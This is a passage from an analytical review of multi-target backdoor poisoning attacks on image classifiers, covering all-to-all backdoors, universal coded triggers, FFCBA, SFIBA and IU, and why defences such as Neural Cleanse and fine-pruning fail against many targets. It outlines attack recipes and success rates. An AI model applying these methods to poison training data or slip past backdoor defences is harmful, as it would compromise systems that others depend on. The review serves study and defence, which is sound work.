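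To see why, suppose the patch had the same effect on every image, adding a fixed amount $a_k$ to the score of each class $k$. That would be enough for a many-to-one backdoor, because a large $a_{\text{dog}}$ turns every triggered image into a dog. In an all-to-all backdoor, birds must become cats. The network gives a clean bird a higher score for "bird" than for "cat", so the patch has to raise the cat score more, which means that $a_{\text{cat}}$ must be larger than $a_{\text{bird}}$. Cats must become deer, so $a_{\text{deer}}$ must be larger still. Following the mapping through all ten classes gives

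$$a_{\text{bird}}<a_{\text{cat}}<a_{\text{deer}}<\dots<a_{\text{automobile}}<a_{\text{bird}},$$

which is impossible. Two targets are enough to cause the same problem if dogs must become trucks and trucks must become dogs. The effect of the patch therefore has to depend on what else the image shows.

Wang and colleagues measured how attack success changed with the number of target classes on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using a white square as the trigger and 100 poisoned images (0.2% of the training set). The attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target class, less than 72% with two, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten.

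Part of this decline may simply be due to each target having fewer poisons. With one target, all 100 poisons train the network towards the same label, but with ten targets there are only about ten poisons for each. This can't explain the whole decline, because with a 0.5% budget and two targets, the success rate was only 81.7% even though each target had 125 poisons on average, more than the 100 that the single target had.

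The training curves also suggest that the task itself is harder with ten targets than with one. The network's loss on the poisons fell rapidly in the first epochs when there was one target, but was higher than the loss on clean images when there were ten.

The need to recognise the class also limits the success rate of an all-to-all backdoor, which can hardly exceed the network's accuracy on clean images. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, it will normally assign the triggered dog image to the cat's target class. A many-to-one backdoor does not have this limit. With a 5% poisoning budget, it succeeded 97.4% of the time, although the same type of network classified only 91.7% of clean images correctly.

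For the same reason, the trigger shouldn't hide too much of the image. In tests with five targets, small patches reached a success rate of about 90%, while patterns blended into the whole image stayed below 80% with the same budget. Wang and colleagues suggest that the blended patterns interfere with the features the network needs to identify the class.

### Choosing which class goes where

Earlier all-to-X attacks assigned targets at random or sent each class to the next. Wang and colleagues improved the success rate by choosing the mapping more carefully, without changing the trigger or using more poisons. Their method has four steps:

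1. Train a surrogate model on the clean dataset.
2. Average the features of the images in each class $i$ to get a position $P_i$, and calculate the distance $d_{i,j}=\lVert P_i-P_j\rVert$ between every two classes.
3. Sort the classes into $X$ groups of similar classes with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Give each group $C$ a different target class $\mathcal{G}(C)$, choosing the targets that maximise

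$$\sum_{C}\sum_{j\in C}d_{j,\mathcal{G}(C)}.$$

The sum adds up the distances between every source class and its target. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every combination.

With five target classes on CIFAR-10, the method maps airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks to "dog"; cats and dogs to "truck"; birds and deer to "automobile"; frogs to "airplane"; and horses to "frog".

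Grouping similar classes lets the network separate the groups with simpler boundaries. It probably also makes some mistakes harmless, because a cat that the network confuses with a dog still goes to "truck".

Some label-flipping attacks choose the target class most similar to the source because the attacker wants the network to confuse the two. A backdoor attacker prefers a distant target because the network should still distinguish the classes when the trigger is absent. Wang and colleagues argue that features shared by the source and target interfere with learning the backdoor.

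The table gives the average gain over random or next-class mappings, in percentage points. CIFAR-100 has small images like those in CIFAR-10, but 100 classes.

| Dataset | Few targets | Half the classes as targets | All classes as targets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 (2 targets) | 9.2 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.8 (10 targets) | 17.5 | 5.7 | 16.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 22.0 (20 targets) | 14.0 | 6.4 | 14.1 |

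The gains are larger on the two datasets with more classes, where a random mapping is less likely to be good. They shrink when every class is a target, because each group then contains only one class, so grouping can't help.

A further test on CIFAR-100 tested the two parts of the method separately. With 20 targets, replacing the chosen groups with random ones lowered the success rate by 23.8 points, while replacing the chosen targets with random ones lowered it by only 0.8. Grouping accounts for most of the improvement when there are few targets. With 100 targets, random targets lowered the success rate by 7.1 points. The evidence that distant targets help is weaker. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between distance and success in all-to-all attacks, but they say it wasn't statistically significant.

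Even with a good mapping, attacking several targets is harder than attacking one. With five targets and a 0.2% budget on CIFAR-10, the optimised mapping raised the success rate from 50.7% to about 73%, compared with 87.8% for a single target. On TinyImageNet, a 0.5% budget (500 poisons, or an average of 2.5 for each of the 200 classes) was too small for either kind of mapping, and Wang and colleagues left it out of the average gains.

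The attacker needs the training data to find the mapping, but doesn't need access to the victim's network. When the surrogate network had a different design or was trained with a different optimiser, the success rate changed by at most 3.3 points. This makes sense because the attacker only uses the surrogate to find which classes resemble each other.

The drawback is that the attacker no longer chooses the target class for each source class. Wang and colleagues suggest fixing the pairs that matter and letting the algorithm choose the rest, but they leave studying this option to future work.

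### A separate trigger for each target

When each target class has its own trigger, the network doesn't have to recognise the image's class. Each trigger works like a many-to-one backdoor, and the attacker can change targets later by using a different trigger. For example, an attacker might plant a backdoor that makes a face-recognition system identify them as an employee called Bob. If Bob leaves the company and his data is deleted, that backdoor becomes useless, but an attacker who also planted triggers for other employees can switch to one of them.

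When a backdoor targets many classes, it is difficult to make the triggers different enough. One-to-N (2020) uses patches of different intensity, which become hard to tell apart as the number of targets grows. Marksman (2022) trains a network to generate the triggers, but the attacker must control the victim's training. The universal backdoor doesn't require this control and works on ImageNet with very few poisoned images per class.

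Two newer attacks come from the same research group. *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses correct labels, while *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses false labels with triggers designed to be invisible. Both papers test ordinary classifiers with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. FFCBA has two versions, FSBA and FMBA. The table gives average success rates over all target classes, measured on ResNet-type and VGG networks.

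| Attack | Labels | Budget | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet100 | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-N | false | 20% | 42–61% | 10–12% | training data |
| Marksman | false | 10% | 99.6–100% | 99.5–99.9% | control over training |
| FFCBA (FSBA) | correct | 0.4% | 99.8–99.9% | 99.9–100% | training data and a similar network |
| FFCBA (FMBA) | correct | 0.4% | 99.9% | 99.3–99.4% | training data |
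| SFIBA | false | 2.5–3% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.2–99.6% | training data |

### Clean-label triggers for every class

Clean-label backdoors are harder to create because the network can learn to recognise a dog labelled "dog" without using the trigger. Yin and colleagues tried to extend two existing clean-label attacks to several targets by generating different noise for each class. The extended attacks had average success rates of only 11% and 15%.

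FFCBA uses a generator network that takes an image and a class and produces faint noise. The attacker trains the generator so that this noise contains strong features of the chosen class, then adds "dog" noise to some training images of dogs, "frog" noise to some of frogs, and so on, leaving the labels correct. At test time, adding "dog" noise to a picture of a parrot should make the network classify it as a dog.

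The two versions differ in how the attacker trains the generator. In FSBA, the attacker first adds fine detail from another image to a picture of a dog, which makes a surrogate model less likely to classify it as a dog. The generator then learns to add noise that makes the surrogate classify it as a dog again. In FMBA, the attacker first uses pictures of other classes to train the generator to add noise that makes the surrogate classify them as dogs, then adjusts the noise using pictures of dogs. This gives the generator many more examples for each class.

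The extra examples matter when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. When the surrogate was a ResNet-18 and the victim was a vision transformer, FSBA's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 74%, while FMBA still reached 99.9%. On Animals90, a dataset of 90 kinds of animals, both versions succeeded at least 99.3% of the time when the victim was ResNet-18 or VGG19.

In both versions, the attacker needs labelled images of every class to train the surrogate and the generator, and must be able to alter images in every class. A 0.4% budget allows 20 poisoned images per class on CIFAR-10 and an average of about five per class on ImageNet. If classes average fewer than 250 images, it allows an average of less than one per class.

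The triggers also have some effect without any poisoning, since noise with strong dog features can fool an ordinary network. On ImageNet100, FMBA's noise succeeded 30% of the time on a clean VGG19 and 27% on a clean DenseNet121. Poisoning raised both rates to over 99%, so it accounts for most of the effect. Yin and colleagues used pretrained networks, so it is unclear how well the attack works on networks trained from scratch.

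### A place in the image for every class

SFIBA distinguishes its triggers by their position. The attacker divides the image into small square blocks separated by gaps, and assigns each target class one block and one of the three colour channels. To add a trigger, the attacker slightly changes the frequency pattern within that block, adjusting the strength for each image to keep the change hard to see. Neighbouring blocks use horizontal and vertical patterns to make their triggers more distinct. The gaps reduce the risk that triggers overlap when the trainer shifts or crops the images.

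This attack needs no surrogate model and no knowledge of the network. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was at least 99% for each of the ten target classes. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes of German traffic signs, the average success rate was at least 99.6%. The poisoning budget was 3% for these two datasets and 2.5% for ImageNet100.

In SFIBA, the attacker picks images at random and gives them the label of the target class, so it isn't a clean-label attack. On ImageNet100, this gives about 99% of the poisoned images a wrong label. A person checking the dataset might not see the trigger but could still notice a parrot labelled "dog".

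The number of blocks also limits how many classes the attacker can target. The block sizes that Yin and colleagues chose allow 12 targets in a CIFAR-10 image, 48 in a 64-by-64-pixel traffic-sign image and 300 in a 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet100 image. To target every class in a dataset with 1,000 classes, the attacker would need smaller blocks. Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels with the same relative spacing would give 3,072 combinations of position and colour in a 256-by-256-pixel image, but Yin and colleagues tested blocks that small only on CIFAR-10 with a single target.

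## Can poisons in one class make an attack on another class easier?

SFIBA keeps the triggers for different classes as separate as possible so that they don't interfere with each other. Schneider and colleagues instead gave similar classes similar triggers in their universal backdoor, so that learning one trigger would help the network learn the others.

### The cost of attacking each class separately

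Schneider and colleagues estimated that attacking every class separately would require poisoning more than 10% of the dataset. For example, 200 poisons per class would make up almost 16% of ImageNet-1K. To attack all the classes with only one or two poisons each, the attacker needs poisons aimed at some classes to make attacks on others easier.

They call this effect *inter-class poison transferability*. If $A$ and $B$ are two sets of classes with no class in common, and $\text{ASR}_y$ is the attack success rate with target class $y$, they define it as

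$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\text{ASR}_a\uparrow\;\Longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\text{ASR}_b\uparrow.$$

In words, raising the average success rate on the classes in $A$ also raises it on the classes in $B$.

### How similar classes get similar triggers

The attacker needs the labelled training data and a surrogate model, but no access to the victim's network. For ImageNet-1K, the surrogate was a public pretrained ResNet-18. The attack has five steps:

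1. Run 25 images of each class through the surrogate and record their features.
2. Compress the features to 30 dimensions.
3. Average the compressed features of each class $y$ to get its mean $M_y$, then average all the class means to get the centre $c$.
4. Give each class a code of 30 bits. Bit $i$ is 1 if $M_{y,i}>c_i$ and 0 otherwise.
5. For each poison, pick a random training image, add a trigger that displays the code of the target class, and change the label to that class. Every class gets the same number of poisons.

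The compression in the second step uses linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. It looks for directions $v$ in feature space that maximise

$$\frac{v^\top S_B\,v}{v^\top S_W\,v},$$

where $S_B$ measures how far apart the class means are and $S_W$ measures how much images vary within their own class. This keeps the features that best distinguish the classes.

Schneider and colleagues tested two ways of displaying the code. The patch version is a grid of black and white squares in the top left corner. Each square is 8 by 8 pixels, and together they cover 3.8% of the image. The blend version divides the whole image into 30 rectangles and tints each with one of two colours at 20% strength.

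### A worked example with four classes and three bits

Suppose there are four classes, and linear discriminant analysis compresses the features to three dimensions, the most it can produce for four classes. With the class means in the table, the centre is $(0.5,\,0.2,\,0.1)$.

| Class | Class mean | Difference from the centre | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2.0, −1.0, 0.6) | (1.5, −1.2, 0.5) | 101 |
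| cat | (1.6, −1.4, −0.8) | (1.1, −1.6, −0.9) | 100 |
| bird | (0.8, 1.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 1.4, 0.3) | 111 |
| airplane | (−2.4, 1.6, 0.2) | (−2.9, 1.4, 0.1) | 011 |

In this example, the first dimension separates animals from machines and the second separates things that fly from things that don't. The third has no obvious meaning. The codes for dog and cat differ in one bit, while those for cat and airplane differ in all three.

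Now suppose the attacker makes many poisons for cat, bird and airplane but only one for dog. The network can learn from the cat and bird poisons that a 1 in the first position goes with animals, and from the cat poisons that a 0 in the second position goes with things that don't fly. The bird and airplane poisons provide examples of a 1 in the third position. The dog code is a new combination of bits, but the network has already seen each bit many times.

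In a simple model, each 1 in the trigger moves the image's features up one unit in that dimension, and each 0 moves them down one unit. A class's score changes by the inner product of this movement with the class's difference from the centre. The dog trigger then raises the dog score by $1.5+1.2+0.5=3.2$ and the cat score by 1.8, and lowers the bird score by 0.8 and the airplane score by 4.2. The dog score gains the most, even though the dog trigger hardly appears in the training data. With random codes, learning what a bit means in one class's trigger would not help the network with the other classes.

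Similar classes can end up with the same code because their means often fall on the same side of the centre. Schneider and colleagues say that 30 bits were too few to tell all 1,000 classes apart, even though 30 bits allow more than a billion codes. Two classes with the same code have the same trigger, so their success rates can't add up to more than 100%.

### Two poisons per class on ImageNet-1K

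For comparison, Schneider and colleagues gave each class a random pattern of coloured squares, the same size as the coded trigger and in the same position. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on each poisoned dataset. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over all 1,000 target classes.

| Poisons | Share of training set | Per class | Coded patch | Random patch | Coded blend | Random blend |
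|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 8 | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

A success rate of 0.1% means that the triggers had no effect. A network unaffected by them gives each image the same prediction whichever trigger the attacker adds, and that prediction matches one target class in 1,000.

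With two poisons per class, the coded patch was highly effective, and the poisons did not lower accuracy on clean images. The success rate averaged about 80% across classes, but it was 98% or more for half of them and zero for at least one.

With eight poisons per class, the random patches succeeded every time, probably because no two classes shared a trigger. The coded patches succeeded 95.7% of the time on average. Shared codes could account for this whole shortfall, since 43 pairs of classes with identical codes would be enough to cause it.

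Attacking every class with random patches required poisoning only 0.62% of the training set, not 10%, even though the triggers for different classes were unrelated. Coded patches therefore reduce the number of poisons needed by a factor of perhaps two to four, not a hundred. Random patches may need so few poisons because the network learns to use the patch once, instead of learning 1,000 separate backdoors, and then needs only a few examples to memorise each pattern.

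Stopping training early prevented the attack with random patches, because the network learned them only after about 70 epochs, when it began to overfit the training images. It learned the coded patches gradually, along with the ordinary classes, so stopping early enough to avoid them would also make the classifier less accurate.

### From 2,000 to 6,000 classes

Schneider and colleagues then added 12,000 poisons to each of three larger datasets. The victim's network was ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-18, and the surrogate was a public CLIP model.

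| Classes | Poisons per class | Share of dataset | Coded triggers | Random triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.40% | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.22% | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 0.15% | 47.31% | 0.02% |

On 2,000 classes, the codes gave no advantage, because six poisons per class were enough for random triggers to work too. On 4,000 classes, the coded triggers usually worked and the random ones had no effect, which is the strongest evidence for the method.

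According to the paper's abstract, the attack succeeds in "controlling models with up to 6000 classes" by poisoning 0.15% of the training set. Its success rate in that setting was 47.31%. That is nearly 3,000 times the rate expected if the triggers had no effect, but the attack failed more than half the time, so "controlling" is a generous description. The average doesn't show whether the attack worked about half the time for most classes or nearly always for half of them.

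In experiments by Schneider and colleagues, poisoning about 0.15% of the data gave a success rate of 80.1% with 1,000 classes but only 47.31% with 6,000. The networks and surrogates also differed, so the number of classes may not be the only cause. The researchers expect that still larger datasets, such as LAION-5B, will need a smaller share of poisons, but these results don't support that.

### One poison in each of 100 classes

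To measure transferability directly, Schneider and colleagues kept exactly one poison in each of 100 ImageNet-1K classes and spread a growing number of poisons evenly over the other 900. As they added poisons to the 900 classes, the attack success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%.

They also tried concentrating the additional poisons in fewer classes. Each row of the table has 4,600 poisons in total, or 0.36% of the training set.

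| Classes with additional poisons | Average number in each | Success rate on the 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5 | 72.77% |
| 600 | 7.5 | 70.45% |
| 300 | 15 | 71.78% |
| 100 | 45 | 67.72% |

Spreading the additional poisons over 900 classes instead of 100 made little difference. An attacker can therefore use poisons wherever they are easiest to place. For example, someone who buys expired domains could put up images with triggers that match whatever captions those domains have.

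When Schneider and colleagues repeated the experiment with random triggers, poisons in the other classes did not raise the success rate on the 100 classes. This suggests that the effect comes from the related codes and not just from having more triggered images. However, the comparison is informative only if the network has learned the random triggers for the heavily poisoned classes, and it had barely begun to learn them when 5,000 poisons were spread over all 1,000 classes. Testing random triggers therefore requires at least eight poisons in each of the other classes.

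### Does protecting one class require protecting them all?

Schneider and colleagues conclude that protecting a single class requires protecting the entire dataset. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because each of the 100 classes still contained a poison. Completely protecting those classes would have removed these poisons, and the experiment doesn't show whether the attack would have worked without them. In the worked example with four classes, the dog trigger could succeed without any dog poisons, but that example was a simplified model.

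The result is more worrying for a defender who can only partly clean a class. If other classes remain poisoned, an attacker could still succeed most of the time after the defender removes four of the class's five poisons. The last poison may be difficult to find among about 1,300 images.

Random triggers showed no such effect, so it isn't a general property of poisoned data. Protecting one target class may work against an attacker who uses unrelated triggers, even if the rest of the dataset is poisoned. But the attacker chooses the triggers, so a defender can't rely on them being unrelated. Protecting the whole dataset is therefore a reasonable precaution, although the experiment doesn't prove that it's necessary.

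It also applies only to target classes. To protect birds as a source class, the defender would have to stop triggers from changing the predictions for bird images, and keeping poisons out of the bird class may not do that. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) tested a system that groups images without using labels. The attacker poisoned only one class of a ten-class ImageNet subset, but the trigger also affected images from other classes. Accuracy was 89.3% on clean images and 80.5% on triggered ones. This is a different kind of transfer, since it extends the trigger to new source classes but doesn't help the attacker reach new target classes.

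### What later tests confirm

Yin and colleagues compared both of their own attacks with the universal backdoor. In their FFCBA paper, the universal backdoor succeeded at least 99.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, Animals90 and ImageNet100, with a 0.62% budget. In their SFIBA paper, where the trainer did not shift or crop the images, its success rate was 94.45% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-type network and over 99% in the other tests. The two papers give identical figures for ImageNet100, so these probably come from the same experiment.

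These results independently confirm that the attack works, including on pretrained networks, which Schneider and colleagues had left to future research. They don't confirm that it needs unusually few poisons. A 0.62% budget means 31 poisons per class on CIFAR-10 and about eight on ImageNet100. On ImageNet-1K, eight per class were enough even for random patches. None of these comparisons tested whether poisons in some classes make attacks on other classes easier.

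Yin and colleagues also criticise the universal backdoor for requiring precise knowledge of the victim's model, but this seems too strong. On ImageNet-1K, the surrogate had the same design as the victim's network, which may have helped. But on the larger datasets, the surrogate was a CLIP model with a very different design, and the attack still succeeded 91.75% of the time with 4,000 classes.

Their objection that the triggers are poorly suited to small images is more convincing. Thirty squares of 8 by 8 pixels contain 1,920 pixels, while a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024, so the attacker needs smaller squares or a shorter code. With ten classes, linear discriminant analysis can produce at most nine dimensions anyway. Still, the attack worked well on CIFAR-10 in Yin and colleagues' own tests.

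### Visible triggers and false labels

Both kinds of trigger are visible. The blend version, which has no solid patch, had almost no effect with two poisons per class. Nearly all the poisons also have false labels, as in SFIBA.

FFCBA avoids false labels, but Yin and colleagues tested it on at most 100 classes. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues describe another attack, which can use either correct or false labels. The attacker trains a network on clean data, then uses it to compute faint noise that pushes each image toward the chosen class. Poisoning strengthens the victim network's response to this noise. The attacker has to know the design of the victim's network. The largest dataset in the paper's tests was TinyImageNet, with 200 classes.

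The closest successor on ImageNet-1K makes the triggers harder to see but keeps the false labels. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, start from the same kind of code, with 50 bits instead of 30. They link two classes if their codes differ in fewer than five bits, and give the link the weight

$$w=0.1^{\,d/5},$$

where $d$ is the number of bits that differ. A difference of one bit gives a weight of 0.63, and a difference of four bits gives 0.16. A graph convolutional network, which shares information between linked classes, then generates a noise pattern for each class. The attacker trains it to make a surrogate predict the chosen class while keeping the noise faint.

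Lin and colleagues compare IU only with the blend version of the universal backdoor. The table adds the patch version, using the original results.

| Poisons per class | IU | Universal backdoor, blend | Universal backdoor, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.0% | 0.4% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 85.8% | 74.9% | 95.5% |
| 8 | 93.8% | 92.9% | 95.7% |

IU therefore makes the triggers less visible but has a lower success rate than the patch. According to its abstract, it reaches up to 91.3% success with budgets as low as 0.16%, or two poisons per class, but the detailed results show 72.0% for that budget. The figures for the blend version match those of Schneider and colleagues exactly, so they were probably copied and don't count as an independent replication.

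### Do the links between classes matter?

IU provides some indirect evidence that related triggers reinforce each other. When Lin and colleagues removed all the links between classes, the attack's success rate fell from 91.3% to 15.13%. (They give the budget as 0.062%, which is less than one poison per class, but the same 91.3% appears elsewhere with a budget of 0.62%.) Adding too many links also lowered the success rate, to 77.6%.

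Removing the links mattered much less when the noise was more visible. At the most visible setting, it lowered the success rate only from 93.1% to 83.9%. The classifier may be able to learn a strong trigger from the few poisons that carry it, but need poisons with similar triggers to learn a faint one.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of poisons in other classes, because removing the links also changes the noise patterns, which may have become worse at fooling networks. The attacker optimises the noise against a ResNet-18 surrogate, and the victim's network in the main tests was also a ResNet-18, so some of the noise might have worked without any poisoning. With a vision transformer as the victim, IU succeeded 5.1% of the time with two poisons per class and 75.4% with eight.

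The results on CIFAR-10 are also consistent with transferability. Eight poisons per class gave a success rate of only 23.3%, compared with 93.8% on ImageNet-1K. Lin and colleagues think ten classes are too few for the triggers to reinforce each other strongly. But CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller, so the number of classes may not fully explain the difference.

### Reaching a target that has no poisons

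A stronger form of transfer would let the attacker reach targets that have no poisons. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on image-captioning models.

To make a poison, the attacker pastes a small picture into the top left corner of a training image and replaces the caption with one that describes the small picture. The model learns to describe whatever is in the corner and ignore the rest of the image, because the pictures vary too much for it to memorise a list of triggers. The attacker can then choose a new caption at test time and make a trigger for it. To hide the trigger, the attacker replaces the small picture with faint noise, or a meaningless patch, that produces similar features in a public image model.

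The attack worked with captions that the attacker had not used for poisoning. It relies on the captioning model's existing ability to describe unfamiliar pictures, which an ordinary classifier with a fixed list of classes doesn't have. For classifiers, the nearest equivalent would be to repeat the experiment on the 100 ImageNet classes with no poisons in those classes.

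## Do defences built for a single target class stop attacks on many?

A trainer who can't find the poisons in a dataset can still inspect the trained network for a backdoor, try to remove it, or train in a way that keeps the network from learning it. Most of these defences rely on a sign that a backdoor with one target class leaves, and that sign can weaken or disappear when there are several target classes. How this happens depends on whether the targets share one trigger, as in an all-to-all backdoor, or each have their own, as in the universal backdoor.

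### Neural Cleanse and the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for inspecting trained networks, searches for a trigger for each class. For "dog", it looks for the smallest patch that makes the network classify clean images of the other classes as dogs. In a clean network this patch usually has to be large, because it must outweigh everything else in the image. If an attacker has planted a trigger for "dog", a patch of a few pixels may be enough.

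Neural Cleanse then checks whether any class has an unusually small trigger. If $z_k$ is the trigger size for class $k$, the class's score is

$$r_k=\frac{\operatorname{med}(z)-z_k}{1.4826\,\operatorname{med}_j\lvert z_j-\operatorname{med}(z)\rvert}.$$

The score is the distance of a size below the median, divided by the median deviation from that median. The deviation is scaled to match a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A score above 2 is suspicious.

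The table illustrates the test with made-up trigger sizes, in pixels. In the middle column, the attacker has planted a trigger only for dogs, and in the last column, a separate trigger for every class.

| Class | Only dog attacked | All ten attacked |
|---|---|---|
| airplane | 84 | 9 |
| automobile | 91 | 12 |
| bird | 78 | 8 |
| cat | 70 | 10 |
| deer | 75 | 11 |
| dog | 9 | 9 |
| frog | 62 | 11 |
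| horse | 88 | 10 |
| ship | 95 | 13 |
| truck | 80 | 12 |
| **Median size** | 79 | 10.5 |
| **Median deviation** | 9 | 1.5 |
| **Score for dog** | 5.2 | 0.7 |

The dog trigger is equally small in both columns, but it stands out only when the other triggers are large. The test fails well before all ten classes are attacked. If bird, cat and deer get their small triggers one after another, the score for dog falls from 5.2 to 3.9, then 3.2, then 1.9, which is below the threshold.

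An all-to-all backdoor with one shared trigger defeats the test in a different way. The planted patch makes the network classify birds as cats but cats as deer, so no small patch makes it classify images of every class as cats. The triggers for all ten classes therefore stay about as large as in a clean network. Wang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the attacked class had clearly the smallest trigger when there was one target, but that all the triggers were similar in size when there were several.

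### Backdoors that depend on the image

Anti-Backdoor Learning (2021) works during training. It assumes that the network learns the backdoor faster than the main task, so images whose loss falls quickly in the first epochs are probably poisoned. It sets these images aside and later trains the network to unlearn them. An all-to-all backdoor depends on the image's class as well as the trigger, so there is no reason to expect the network to learn it first. The Victim and the Beneficiary (2023), which trains a clean network with the help of a poisoned one, also relies on this difference in speed.

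Two other defences look for triggered images by checking whether the network's prediction changes when the image or the network is altered. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values, while IBD-PSC amplifies some of the network's internal parameters. If the network has overfitted to the trigger, its prediction for a triggered image should stay the same, while predictions for clean images change. But when the prediction also depends on what the image shows, predictions for triggered images are sensitive to these alterations too. In Wang and colleagues' measurements of IBD-PSC, predictions for triggered images remained stable only when there was one target class.

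Fine-pruning removes neurons that respond little to clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor has neurons of its own. An all-to-all backdoor also uses the neurons that recognise ordinary classes, such as birds and cats, and the defender can't remove those without making the classifier worse. Fine-tuning on a small set of trusted images relies on the weaker assumption that further training will erase the backdoor before the training does much damage to the main task.

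These arguments apply mainly to backdoors with a shared trigger, because separate triggers each work like a single-target backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds against the IBD-PSC defence on CIFAR-10, using One-to-N for the separate triggers. With two, five, eight and ten targets, the shared trigger's success rates were 6%, 43%, 52% and 73%, while One-to-N's were all below 40%. However, One-to-N had only moderate success on CIFAR-10 in Yin and colleagues' tests, so the defence may not fully explain its low rates.

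### Six defences on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and the five other named defences on ResNet-18, with a white square as the trigger and 5% of the training set poisoned. With one target class, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time without a defence and less than 12.1% of the time with any of the six. With several target classes, it still succeeded more than 70% of the time in half of the settings.

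The Victim and the Beneficiary shows most clearly how defences weaken as the number of target classes grows. Under its defence, the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time with one target class, 4.6% with two, 59% with five and about 85% with eight or ten. Clean accuracy limits how often an all-to-all attack can succeed, and 85% is close to that limit.

Other results varied widely between repeated runs. With five target classes, the average attack success rate after IBD-PSC was 43%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The defence evidently removed most of the backdoor in some runs and little of it in others, so a defender can't use the average to predict the result of one attempt.

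Wang and colleagues also turned SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, which were designed to detect triggered inputs, into repair methods by having the network unlearn the 1% of training images that looked most suspicious. They lowered Anti-Backdoor Learning's learning rate for unlearning because the original setting damaged clean accuracy. These changes could have weakened the defences, although the same versions stopped the single-target attack.

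How well Anti-Backdoor Learning works also depends on the poison budget. At a budget of 0.2%, it reduced the attack's success rate to less than 4%, whatever the number of targets. With ten targets and the optimised class mapping, the attack's success rate after the defence was 0.7% at a budget of 0.2%, 22% at 0.4% and 62% at 0.6%.

One possible reason is that the defence sets aside a fixed share of the training set. If that share is 1%, as in the adapted versions of the other two defences, it sets aside 500 images. These could include most of the 100 poisons at the lowest budget, but at most a fifth of the 2,500 poisons in the main test. Whatever the reason, an attacker with several targets may need a larger budget to get past this defence than to plant the backdoor.

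### A thousand targets on ImageNet

Schneider and colleagues tested their universal backdoor against fine-tuning, fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and Neural Attention Distillation. The last fine-tunes a copy of the network on trusted images, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activations. The defender had 1% of the clean ImageNet-1K data, or about 13 images per class, and stopped if clean accuracy fell by more than two percentage points.

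With two poisons per class, the weakest version of the attack, none of the defences lowered its success rate by more than ten percentage points. With five per class, the largest drop was one point. Backdoors with unrelated random triggers were just as hard to remove, losing at most two points with eight poisons per class. The resistance therefore doesn't depend on giving similar classes similar triggers.

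Neural Cleanse picks the most suspicious trigger and trains the network to ignore it. Even if this completely stopped attacks on one target class, average attack success over 1,000 classes would fall by only 0.1 points. The measured fall was ten points, almost the same as for fine-tuning, so it probably came from the extra training on clean images.

The number of targets may not explain why the defences failed. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) tested the same types of defence on ImageNet backdoors with only one target, and some of them failed there too. It also gave the defender 1% of the clean data and allowed a two-point loss of accuracy. The single-target attack in the table is BadNets with 4,000 poisons and a small picture of an apple as the trigger. All figures are attack success rates.

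| Defence | One target, 4,000 poisons | 1,000 targets, 2,000 poisons | 1,000 targets, 5,000 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 80.1% | 95.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 23% | 70.3% | 94.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 94% | 73.5% | 95.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 83% | 70.1% | 95.1% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 69% | 73.9% | 94.6% |

Fine-pruning hardly affected either the single-target or the universal backdoor, so its failure against the universal one is weak evidence that having many targets defeats the defence. Schneider and colleagues could prune only 0.1% of the layer before accuracy fell too far.

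The fine-tuning results are the strongest evidence that more targets make a backdoor harder to remove. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 74 percentage points with one target but by at most ten with 1,000. But the experiments differed in the size of the trigger and the number of poisons, and Lukas and Kerschbaum trained only one network for each result in the table. The defence settings may also have mattered, because Lukas and Kerschbaum chose them by trying to remove BadNets from a test network, and Schneider and colleagues reused most of them against the universal backdoor.

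Schneider and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more clean data could completely remove a universal backdoor with two poisoned images per class, but it took about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,466 images. A trainer with that many trusted images might not need the rest, since Fowl and colleagues' network lost less than four points of accuracy when trained on half of ImageNet.

Lukas and Kerschbaum also propose a repair method that needs much less data. It keeps the network's weights close to their old values while pushing its features for each class in new directions. This is meant to move the trusted images to new places in feature space while leaving triggered images, which are missing from the trusted set, where they were. With 2.5% of the clean ImageNet data, about 32,000 images, the method cut the success rate of all six existing attacks they tested to 5% or less. Those attacks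 all had a single target class, so it is unclear how much data the method would need against a universal backdoor.

### Detectors that allow for several targets

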